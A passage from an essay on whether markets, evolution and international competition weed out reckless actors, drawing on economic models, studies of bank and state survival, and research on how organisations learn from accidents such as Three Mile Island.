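| 2% | +9% | −80% | 0.084 | 8 years |
| 5% | +6% | −50% | 0.021 | 34 years |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 20% | −11% | +100% | 0.037 | 19 years |
| 30% | −22% | +200% | 0.116 | 6 years |

A trader who puts the chance of a crash at 30% falls behind faster than one who puts it at 2%. This market selects for accurate beliefs, so a trader can be too cautious to survive.

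A reckless trader can stay ahead for a long time through luck. There is a 35% chance of ten calm years in a row, after which a reckless trader who started with half the wealth would own 70% of it. Even after 50 years, the reckless trader has an 11% chance of being ahead. Prices also move toward the beliefs of whoever gains wealth, because the price of each security is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each trader owns. A security that pays $1 after a crash costs 6 cents at the start and only 4.4 cents after the ten calm years, although the risk is still 10%. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the least mistaken trader eventually owns everything, and the price stays wrong permanently.

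Patience can make up for a wrong belief. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as

ln β − I,

where I is the relative entropy and β measures patience, which in this example equals the share of wealth the trader saves each year. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If the accurate trader spends 5% of their wealth a year, a rival who puts the chance of a crash at 5% can drive them out by spending less than about 3%.

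### Risks that nobody can trade

The hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot bet on every outcome. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple, so the optimist saves more and grows richer. Ten periods after the two had equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth, because the market offers no way to bet against the optimist's mistake. In a related example, adding a security that allows such bets eliminates the optimist instead.

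The largest dangers are hard to trade in this way. Nobody could collect on a bet that civilization will end, and a careful state can't easily buy a security that pays out when a rival's laboratory leaks a pathogen. The careful state therefore gains no wealth at its rival's expense by judging the danger better.

Growth also changes the result. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that the less risk-averse trader survives in a growing economy. Blume and Easley point out that this can happen even without risk. In these models, the same number measures both risk aversion and reluctance to postpone spending, and in a growing economy that reluctance makes the more risk-averse traders save too little.

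### Overconfident traders

Economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs or meaningless information "noise traders". In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors because they take more risk. Noise traders' changing opinions also make prices unpredictable, which discourages better-informed people from betting against them.

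The earlier calculations on repeated bets showed that higher expected returns don't guarantee survival. But De Long, Shleifer and colleagues argued in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991) that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to dominate. These traders are almost certain to end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

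This can happen because rational investors are often more cautious than the fastest-growing strategy requires. Suppose shares return six percentage points a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A fairly cautious investor who knows this might put half their wealth into shares, which gives a long-run growth rate 2.5 points above the safe return. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size puts everything into shares, and their wealth grows at a rate four points above the safe return. After 50 years, the mistaken investor is typically about twice as rich. A larger mistake is ruinous, though. Someone who thinks the variance is an eighth of its true size borrows to hold shares worth four times their wealth, and their long-run growth rate is eight points below the safe return.

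Blume and Easley raise two objections to the 1991 result. The first is that it takes prices as fixed, so the noise traders are not really trading with anyone. If they came to own most of the market, their demand would move prices, and accurate traders might profit from that. The second concerns De Long and colleagues' argument that bad luck ruins individual noise traders while a lucky few keep the group's share rising. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders. In any fixed, finite group, every noise trader's share eventually shrinks towards zero, and so does the group's. A large group can still last for centuries, like the reckless actors discussed earlier.

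### How slowly wrong traders vanish

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, accepts that traders with wrong beliefs disappear if everyone has the same preferences, but finds the process "excessively slow" when his model uses realistic numbers. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate.

For a rough estimate of the timescale, suppose an economy's annual growth has a standard deviation of three percentage points. One trader estimates average growth correctly, another overestimates it by 0.3 points, and both value wealth by its logarithm. The mistaken trader's wealth typically falls by 0.5% a year relative to the accurate trader's, so this ratio takes about 139 years to halve. Even then, the mistaken trader has a 28% chance of being the richer of the two.

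Selection is much faster if traders make many separate mistakes. If someone made an equally large error about each of 20 unrelated assets, the ratio would halve every seven years. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) estimate that an investor whose expected returns are off by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. A state with one dangerous programme is closer to Yan's case, because it is making one large bet that is rarely won or lost.

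### Preferences that keep wrong traders alive

Borovička (2013) found in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* that traders with wrong beliefs can survive indefinitely or even take over the market in a model with separate parameters for risk aversion and the reluctance to postpone spending.

A trader with very little of the market's wealth has almost no influence on prices, so prices reflect the other trader's beliefs. Some assets then look like bargains to the poorer trader. If the prospect of high returns makes people save more, the poorer trader may save enough to recover. Optimists also benefit because they hold more of the risky assets that pay higher average returns.

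QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a teaching text, gives formulas for working out which traders survive. Suppose growth again has a standard deviation of three points, and both traders have a risk aversion of 5 and a willingness to postpone spending (the intertemporal elasticity of substitution) of 1.5. A trader who overestimates growth by 0.3 points then drives out an accurate one, but if the overestimate is 1.5 points, both survive. A trader who underestimates growth by 0.3 points is driven out. Borovička considers preferences of this general kind plausible because they help explain the prices of real assets. If he is right, slightly optimistic traders can outlast accurate ones in a market, and slightly pessimistic traders can be eliminated.

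### Newcomers and imitators

In most of these models, the same traders live forever. Real traders retire or die, and their successors may repeat mistakes that the market had nearly eliminated. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which newcomers start with random beliefs and ignore everything that happened before they arrived. Traders never stop disagreeing, and the market does not favour those with accurate beliefs, even though everyone can trade every risk. Unusually, the model sets the true probability of an event to the average of everyone's opinion, so traders have no fixed probability to learn.

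But turnover also weakens selection when the truth is fixed. In the crash example, suppose that 2% of all wealth passes to newcomers each year, and half of that 2% goes to people who think the chance of a crash is 2%. Ignoring luck, the reckless group's share of wealth settles at about 10%. If mistakes cost only 0.5% a year, as in the growth example, the mistaken group keeps about 44%.

Traders who copy successful traders can still be ruined. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) describes a market in which two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other while a third copies whoever is ahead. The third trader always switches just after the new leader has made its gains, and the small losses from switching late add up to ruin.

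### Kuhle's two ferries

Even if a market selected the traders who judged risks best, they might all be ruined together. Kuhle's *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) describes two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while irrational passengers are split between the two. If the sound ferry sinks and the leaky one does not, only irrational passengers survive.

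The full model works like Zhang and colleagues' example of shared weather, but without offspring. In each round, option A is the right choice for everyone with probability P > ½, and option B is right otherwise. Everyone who chooses wrongly dies. Rational people always choose A, so their group survives t rounds with probability Pᵗ. Other types choose A with some probability φ between 0 and 1, so if there are enough of them, some will have chosen correctly in every round.

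If P, the chance that A is right in a given round, is 0.9, rational people, who always choose A, have a 12% chance as a group of lasting 20 rounds. If a million people instead each choose A 90% of the time, each has only about a 2% chance of lasting 20 rounds, but about 1,500 of them survive if A is right 18 times and B twice.

Kuhle's proof that the mixed types survive forever assumes an unlimited number of people. In a finite population whose survivors have no children, variety delays extinction but does not prevent it. Nine-tenths of the mixed group die each time B is right, and a group of a million would typically be gone after about 42 rounds, compared with an average of ten for the rational group.

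Kuhle finds the same pattern among investors. Rational investors each reduce their risk by holding a little of every asset, so they all end up with the same portfolio, and a severe enough crash ruins them together. Investors who bet everything on a single randomly chosen asset are more likely to fail, but a few of them will have picked an asset that held its value.

The model has no completely safe option. If there were one, people who always chose it would survive, but if risk-takers had more children on average, a population containing both kinds of people would eventually outnumber them. Making the same cautious choice therefore protects a group from extinction only if that choice is really safe. If every careful state relied on the same vaccine, one hidden flaw could destroy them all.

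The remedy does not require recklessness, because cautious actors can be cautious in different ways. Suppose two sound ferries each have an independent 10% chance of sinking on any trip. If the passengers split up between them, the chance of losing everyone on a given trip is 1%. If the survivors restore their numbers after each trip, the group has an 82% chance of lasting 20 trips.

### Firms that outlive their usefulness to owners

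Friedman's argument about firms has another weakness, because a firm's owners can do well even if the firm does not survive. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners decide how much profit to take out of the firm. Owners who want the largest expected payments, valuing earlier ones more, never leave more than a certain amount in the firm. A long enough run of losses will exhaust that amount, so these firms are certain to fail eventually.

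If a firm's reserve covers four bad years and each year has a 40% chance of being bad, any given five years have about a 1% chance of all being bad. Firms that keep building up reserves have some chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise profits.

### Banks in the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Risky banks failed more often in the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, 168 American banks with insured deposits failed, about 2% of the total. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White studied the failures of 2009 and found that banks with little capital and many loans to property developers were more likely to fail. Among large banks around the world, Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that those with the best share returns in 2006 did especially badly in the crisis, while those with more capital and more funding from deposits did better.

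Banks also seem to stay reckless or cautious for years, as they must for markets to eliminate the reckless ones. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis, when Russia defaulted on its debt, were more likely to fail a decade later. These results fit the argument that recklessness raises the chance of failure. They also show that many fragile banks survived the 1998 crisis.

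Careful firms sometimes gained when reckless rivals failed. JPMorgan Chase, which had cut back on subprime mortgages before the crisis, bought the investment bank Bear Stearns and the banking business of Washington Mutual cheaply in 2008. But the Federal Reserve had to finance part of the Bear Stearns deal, and when many banks were in trouble at once, few were strong enough to take over the failing ones.

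Governments rescued many banks during the 2008 financial crisis. In October 2008 the US Treasury committed $125 billion to nine large banks, both strong and weak. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had assets worth about 31 times its shareholders' capital, and its rival Morgan Stanley about 33 times. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Morgan Stanley survived with a large investment from a Japanese bank, loans from the Federal Reserve and $10 billion from the Treasury. Survival is therefore poor evidence that a bank had been careful.

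Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole explained in 2012 how the expectation of rescue can encourage banks to take the same risks as one another. In their model, banks can earn more by borrowing for short periods to fund long-term investments, but they need new loans in a crisis. The central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but this benefits every borrower and imposes costs on the rest of the economy. It will therefore cut rates if most banks are in danger, but not to save just one.

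Suppose a risky strategy earns a bank an extra 3 in each normal year, and a crisis comes one year in ten. The crisis costs a risky bank 50 if nobody helps and 10 if the central bank cuts rates. On average, the strategy loses 2.3 a year without help and gains 1.7 with it. Reckless banks get into trouble at the same time, which makes them more fragile as a group when nobody can rescue them, but in this model it also makes a rescue more likely. A bank therefore does better by matching the others, whether they are careful or reckless.

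Even when a reckless bank failed, the people who ran it could still profit. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They lost most of the value of the shares they still held, but they kept the bonuses and the proceeds of the sales.

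## How overconfidence and aggression can outcompete caution

A trader can refuse a bad deal and keep their money, but an animal that backs away from food loses it to any rival that stays. States disputing a province are in much the same position. In these contests, a contender can lose by underestimating its own strength, and overconfidence can spread for different reasons than those that keep overconfident traders in business.

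### The value of claiming too readily

In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model of two contenders who want a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that contender gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, nobody gets it. Each contender has only an imperfect estimate of its rival's strength and claims the prize if it believes it is stronger.

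Suppose that each contender is equally likely to see its rival as one unit stronger or one unit weaker than it really is, and that differences in strength of every size are equally common. An unbiased contender correctly judges which of the two is stronger whenever the real difference is more than one unit. When the difference is smaller, it claims half the time, whether or not it is stronger.

Now let one contender overrate itself by one unit while its rivals stay unbiased. When it is slightly stronger, by less than one unit, it always claims instead of doing so half the time. Its rival fights half the time, so each extra claim is worth r − c/2. When it is weaker by between one and two units, it claims half the time instead of never. Its rival always fights and wins, so each of these claims costs c. Both kinds of extra claim are equally common, and overconfidence therefore pays if

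r − c/2 > c, or r > 1.5c.

By the same reasoning, underrating oneself by one unit is an advantage if r is less than a third of c. The table uses c = 2 and shows the combined effect of changing one claim of each kind.

| Value of the prize, r | Effect of overrating oneself | Effect of underrating oneself | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +3 | −8 | Overconfidence |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | Unbiased judgement |
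| 0.5 | −2.5 | +0.25 | Underconfidence |

Once everyone overrates themselves by one unit, nobody gains by becoming more or less confident, as long as r is above 1.5c. Fights are now four times as common, but no prize goes unclaimed. The gain from claiming every prize outweighs the extra fighting only if r is more than 6c. With a prize of 6 and a cost of 2, for example, overconfidence spreads and leaves the average contender worse off.

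Johnson and Fowler found that overconfident populations were stable in a wide range of environments, while unbiased populations were stable only under limited conditions. Their model can also produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident contenders.

### Boldness without false beliefs

In a commentary on the model, *Evolution: Selection for positive illusions*, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out that a perfectly rational contender could make exactly the same claims as an overconfident one without believing anything false. In the example above, it would know that its view of rivals is unreliable and would claim whenever a rival looked less than one unit stronger than itself. Selection acts on what contenders do, so the model cannot show which of the two ways of thinking evolved.

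In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues also find this kind of explanation incomplete. They distinguish a cognitive bias, which can be optimal, from an outcome bias, which is not. A contender with a false belief may still be acting in its own best interest.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. People often rate themselves too highly. In surveys that van Veelen and Nowak cite, 94% of college professors considered themselves above-average teachers. But the philosopher Anneli Jefferson reports evidence against a related theory that overconfidence evolves where success brings large gains and failure brings small losses.

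### Bluffing

Contenders can also mislead each other about their strength. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016), each player has a fixed real strength, a level of overconfidence and a level of bluffing. A player claims the prize if its inflated estimate of its own strength exceeds the strength its rival displays. Players compete with their neighbours in a network and imitate those who do better.

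Bluffing can make overconfidence useful. Suppose two players competing for a prize have real strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, and each bluffs by appearing 0.7 stronger than it is. The stronger player sees a rival with a strength of 1.1, so it backs down unless it overrates itself by more than 0.5. The weaker player sees a rival with a strength of 1.3, so it backs down unless it overrates itself by more than 0.9. If both overrate themselves by 0.6, only the stronger player claims the prize, and it wins without a fight. If both judged themselves accurately, both would back down.

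In the simulations without punishment, players who bluffed little disappeared first. Among the heavy bluffers who remained, the more overconfident did better, and the population ended up high in both bluffing and overconfidence. Li and colleagues then added a penalty that could reset a bluffer exposed in a fight to the population's lowest levels of both traits. Both traits declined, though bluffing always settled at a higher level than overconfidence. When punishment was certain and fights were frequent, overconfidence almost vanished.

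The penalty for exaggerating one's strength works only if fights reveal who is actually strong. Great powers seldom fight one another, so a government's exaggerations about its army can go unchallenged for decades.

### Contests with a single winner

Some contests reward only the best performer. Among elephant seals, a few males father most of the young, and in one sample fewer than 9% of males ever bred. Economists long assumed that such contests, including patent races, would favour risk-takers. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* that whether they do depends on the number of competitors.

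In one model, individuals from a very large population meet in random groups. Each inherits a gamble from its parent and draws a result from it. The individual with the highest result has enough offspring to replace the whole group, and the others have none.

In one example, a cautious type always scores 1, while a gambler scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so both average 1. In groups of two, a gambler beats a cautious rival only one time in three, so the cautious type takes over. But a lone gambler in a group of five still wins one time in three, which is more than an equal share of one in five, and in groups of that size or larger the gamblers take over.

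Even a very poor gamble can spread if groups are large enough and only the top scorer in each group reproduces. Suppose the gamble beats the cautious result only one time in ten, groups have 100 members, and 10% of the population gambles. Gamblers then make up 63% of the population after one generation and more than 99% after two, even though nine in ten of them still miss the top score. Van Veelen and Nowak make a similar point about roulette. People who overrate their skill lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be among those who played often.

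Dekel and Scotchmer say that one gamble tail-dominates another if, for every level above some threshold, it is more likely to produce a result at least that high. In large enough groups, the tail-dominating gamble takes over, however bad its other results are, because only the very highest results matter.

Gamblers have a harder time if the whole population competes in one contest. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another scores 0 or 2. In many separate groups the first type gradually takes over, because it does better in the groups where nobody scores 2. In a single large contest somebody almost always scores 2, so the two types win about equally often. To dominate such a contest, a gambler must be able to reach results that the other type cannot.

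Competition among great powers is a single contest with few contestants. If eight equal powers compete and one tries a gamble with a 10% chance of success, its chance of winning falls from 12.5% to 10%. A bid to dominate a continent is more attractive than this gamble if its chance of success is better than one in eight and cautious powers have no chance of achieving the same dominance. In practice, though, the losers usually survive, and the winner's lead may not last.

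### Staying a great power

*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) applies evolutionary reasoning to conflict between states. It challenges a theory that the international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979. Waltz argued that international competition punishes states that neglect their security, just as markets punish firms that make losses. He borrowed this reasoning from Alchian and Friedman, who had applied it to firms.

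Rendall objects that states rarely die. Norway, Niger and North Korea have all survived with very different policies. Remaining a great power is much harder than surviving. Sweden stopped trying after the seventeenth century and had about three hundred years of relative peace. Prussia kept competing and became the core of the German Empire, which was far more influential but much less secure. Germany twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned.

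Rendall measures a state's fitness by its expected influence over international relations. States that seek influence beyond what security requires are more likely to reach the top, so great powers tend to have expansionist institutions and beliefs. Their leaders may sincerely believe that they are defending their country or serving God, and need not be calculating. Rendall compares great-power politics to a casino, where only people willing to bet heavily get a seat at the top tables.

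A state's methods can also spread after the state has lost. Nationalism helped Napoleon's France conquer much of Europe, and Germans copied it. A united, nationalist Germany then overtook France. By Rendall's measure, French nationalism was a great success as a trait because it spread, even though it failed France.

Aggressors often provoke coalitions that defeat them. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s, then left them surrounded by enemies. Such coalitions are a puzzle for Rendall's theory, because a state that wanted influence might do better by joining an aggressor and sharing the gains. Rendall answers that governments also have to survive at home, and that most people support leaders who oppose an aggressor because they care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

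The theory is hard to test. Rendall argues that it is not circular, since fitness means a state's tendency to gain influence, and how much influence the state actually gains also depends on luck. But with so few great powers, it is difficult to tell that tendency from luck. The theory is also better at explaining why reckless states are prominent than how long they last.

### Three defeated aggressors

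Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all conquered large territories, then lost to coalitions. Defeat ended each regime and its conquests, but most of each country's population survived.

France lost perhaps a million soldiers in Napoleon's wars. The victors restored the monarchy, reduced the country to roughly its borders of 1790, demanded 700 million francs and occupied part of it until 1818. Defeat made France more cautious for about a generation. It remained a great power but did not fight another one for almost forty years. But Napoleon's reputation later helped his nephew, Napoleon III, gain power. He fought Russia and Austria, sent an army to Mexico and in 1870 declared war on Prussia, which captured him within seven weeks.

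Germany's defeats in the two world wars had opposite effects. After 1918 it lost territory and most of its army, yet within 21 years a much more reckless government had started a larger war. More than five million German soldiers died in that war, and Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory. The victors occupied the whole country, and two German states emerged in 1949. West Germany's constitution outlawed preparations for a war of aggression, and in 1954 its government promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. West Germany was far more cautious than its predecessors, and Germany has remained so since reunification in 1990.

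About three million Japanese died in the Second World War, and Japan lost its entire empire, but many of the same people and institutions carried on under very different rules. Emperor Hirohito kept his throne until he died in 1989. Nobusuke Kishi, who had served in the cabinet that attacked Pearl Harbor, became prime minister in 1957. The 1947 constitution, which American officials largely drafted, renounces war, and Japan has not fought one since.

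The difference between 1918 and 1945 suggests that defeat alone does not teach caution. After 1945 the victors occupied Germany and Japan, removed their governments and then protected them as allies. The two countries' new caution came from reform under foreign control. Elimination explains little of it, since both nations survived.

The victors of the Second World War were not the most cautious countries either. Before Germany attacked it in 1941, the Soviet Union had annexed eastern Poland and the Baltic states and invaded Finland. It came out of the war as one of two superpowers. A coalition can also defeat an aggressor without sparing the aggressor's neighbours. Poland, which had threatened neither Germany nor the Soviet Union, lost about one in six of its citizens, a larger share than Germany did.

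A list of famous failures makes aggression look less successful than it was, because it leaves out aggressors that won, at least until they lose a later war. Prussia, for example, won wars against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871 and united Germany as a result.

### Security-seeking at home

Rendall argues that selection acts on politicians as well as states, and that the two kinds of selection can favor different policies. In a democracy, the citizens who pay for a war and fight in it can vote out the leaders who start it. Politicians who put security first therefore tend to win elections, even if a more aggressive policy would bring the country more influence.

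Rendall argues that such countries need not lose ground to aggressive dictatorships, and compares them to firms that their workers own and run. These firms put more weight on protecting jobs than on maximising profits, yet they are no more likely to fail than ordinary firms. They are rare mainly because people seldom start them. Sharing the earnings may make workers more productive, which offsets the profit lost through caution. Similarly, the Western democracies could compete less fiercely than the Soviet Union because they were richer.

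If Rendall is right, caution survived in these countries because the institutions that encouraged it also made them productive. A country that became cautious without any such advantage could still fall behind.

Domestic politics does not always favour security. In the late nineteenth century, European politicians found that nationalism won support at home and made their states more powerful abroad. Domestic and international selection both favoured it, and two world wars followed. Voters may also support a war if their leaders present it as defensive. Rendall thinks NATO expansion increased American influence but made the United States less secure by antagonising a nuclear-armed Russia.

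### When defeat means extinction

Raising the cost of conflict in Johnson and Fowler's model favours caution. If the prize is 6 and the cost of a fight rises from 2 to 20, overconfidence is no longer an advantage and contenders do better by underrating themselves. But the model subtracts the cost from the winnings, so it treats death as a loss that a contender can make up by winning often enough.

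Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, use a model that can represent total loss. Everyone who takes a gamble shares the same luck, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how much of their success depends on that luck. Suppose a gamble doubles the stake nine times in ten and loses it all one time in ten, while the cautious neither grow nor shrink. If the gamblers stake 99% of what they have, their lineage still grows by 17% a generation in the long run. At 99.9% it shrinks by about 6.5%, and at 100% the first loss ends it. Selection can therefore favour gambles with terrible losses as long as enough is left to rebuild from, and Germany and Japan lost far less than 99% of their people.

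In Dekel and Scotchmer's contests, losers leave no offspring even if they survive, so making failed gambles fatal would not help the cautious. The result changes little if a gamble can also destroy the whole group, because cautious members die along with the gamblers. If each of 100 gamblers has an independent 1% chance of destroying their group, about 63% of such groups perish in each round.

Nuclear weapons also hinder the process that stopped the three aggressors. Each lost to a coalition that could invade its territory, and enough people survived on both sides to build a different government. A coalition that tried to invade a nuclear-armed aggressor might be destroyed along with it. Fear of this discourages invasion, which leaves the aggressor in power and free to take more risks.

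Waltz expected new nuclear states to be careful because leaders like Saddam Hussein, who had survived for so long, would not take suicidal risks. Rendall replies that a leader who needs risky policies to stay in power will adopt them or be replaced by someone who does. A leader who calculates the odds can also adjust as soon as weapons become deadlier, but one who overrates their own side may not. If that overconfidence has to be removed by selection, this can happen only after a war has been fought.

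## Learning from other actors' disasters

A government can become more careful by watching another government fight a disastrous war. One disaster can change the behaviour of every actor that sees it, whereas elimination removes only the actor that failed.

Suppose ten actors each have an accident hazard rate of 1% a year, for a combined risk of about 10%. If an accident destroys one of them, the combined risk falls to 9%. If the nine survivors respond by halving their own hazard rates, it falls to 4.5%. In this example, learning reduces the risk more than elimination does if the survivors cut their hazard rates by more than a ninth. If the actor survives its accident, as the Soviet Union survived the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, elimination doesn't reduce the risk, but it still falls to 5% if all ten actors learn from the accident and halve their hazard rates.

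Elimination does better when one actor causes most of the danger. If a reckless actor has a hazard of 9.1% and the other nine have 0.1% each, losing the reckless one cuts the combined risk from 10% to 0.9%, which leaves little risk for the survivors to reduce by learning from the disaster.

Learning makes everyone safer, but it can also weaken selection for restraint. Suppose reckless actors grow one percentage point a year faster than cautious ones, but their yearly risk of destruction is 1.5 points higher. The cautious then gain ground by half a point a year. If everyone learns to halve their risk, the difference in risk shrinks to 0.75 points and the reckless gain ground instead.

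### What learning requires

No one can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the survivors of a lesser disaster can learn from it only if they find out what caused it. Soviet secrecy about Sverdlovsk meant that for years other laboratories had no confirmed accident to learn from.

Observers must then believe that the same thing could happen to them. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear operators could point out that their reactors had a different design and stronger containment. Such convenient explanations are common after accidents. Blaming one careless employee, for example, gives a company no reason to change anything else. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's report that investigators had blamed operators for 70% to 80% of industrial accidents, while a re-examination attributed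 30% to 40% to them.

Finally, people have to keep applying the lesson after memories fade and despite pressure to compete. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff and gave them higher status. According to UT News (2016), deadlines gradually became more important again, and managers went back to treating potential problems as acceptable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts.

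Some industries meet these conditions much better than others. Dahlin and colleagues report that over about 25 years the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%, while the recorded risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, but hospitals clearly improved much less. Hospital staff often don't report mistakes, because they expect managers to blame individuals.

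### Rockets, railroads and banks

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had failed were less likely to fail later than those that had not. A year later, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

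Even actors that retain 89% of a lesson each year forget it fairly fast. If that rate stays constant, they lose half the lesson in six years and 69% in ten. In the example of ten actors, the combined risk would drop to 4.5% after the accident and climb back to 7.6% within a decade.

These figures may be due in large part to the statistical method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated 1,000 random data sets in which nobody learned anything, each with 1,000 attempts and a 1% chance of failure per attempt. They then ran the usual regression, which predicts failure from the number of past successes and failures. Most of the results appeared to show statistically significant learning from failure.

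Grouping attempts by the number of earlier failures shows why. Each group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, except perhaps the last, so the failure in a group always comes after the most successes. In the regression, earlier successes therefore appear to make failure more likely and, to balance this, earlier failures appear to make it less likely.

Bennett and Snyder also examined 111,719 American liver transplants. The usual method again indicated learning, but the effect was only half as large as in random data. In a better test, a patient's risk of dying within a day, normally about 1.1%, was 0.74 percentage points higher if the centre's previous patient had died that quickly. Deaths further back made no clear difference. Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used a similar method but don't claim to have refuted it, since its additional controls may have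 reduced the problem.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. This study is also on Bennett and Snyder's list.

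Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period and found that railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, mainly through outsiders, who investigated accidents and turned the findings into recommendations or regulations. This route can also fail if regulators don't act on the recommendations. The Independent's *Huge number of train accidents due to regulators ignoring safety recs* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration carried out only five of 81 recommendations from the national accident investigators between 2015 and 2024. The agency told Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of the 102 still open, some dating from 1998. It considered most of the others infeasible or already covered by existing rules.

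*Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found that other banks' near-failures helped American banks survive more than outright failures did, and that banks learned more from local cases than from distant ones. Dahlin and colleagues explain that a failed bank disappears and people forget it, while one that recovers can describe how it got into trouble and how it got out. When an actor is eliminated, the survivors can therefore lose the one that knows most about what went wrong.

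### Why near-misses can encourage risk

The banks' near-failures were long and painful, but when luck prevents any harm at all, people tend to draw the opposite lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near-miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near-miss felt safer and chose riskier options than people who did not, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

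The year before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off during an Atlantis launch and damaged a rocket booster. The mission succeeded, and little investigation followed (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). After foam fatally damaged Columbia, the inquiry recommended 29 changes.

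Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near-miss reassures people who see it as a sign of resilience, but can make people more careful if it draws their attention to how close they came to disaster.

### Mutual inspection after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. The accident ruined the reactor but released little radiation.

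Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the problem in time. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, found that the warning had never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

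The meltdown got the industry's attention in a way the near-miss had not. Utility executives later told the regulator, the NRC, that by April and May 1979 many of them had seen that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported in 2011 that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Once a year, INPO privately shows the companies' chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

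These companies had a strong reason to police one another, because a meltdown at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also shared the financial risk, since American law requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes about nuclear policy, calls this arrangement a suicide pact and credits it with the creation of INPO. He adds that a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* comes from the executives' sense that each depended on the others' safety.

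Harm to bystanders weakened selection in favour of caution in the spillover calculations, but at INPO it gave utilities a reason to make each other careful. This kind of mutual policing requires spillover that is serious but survivable, and actors willing to let rivals inspect them. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Firms competing for the same customers would find sharing harder.

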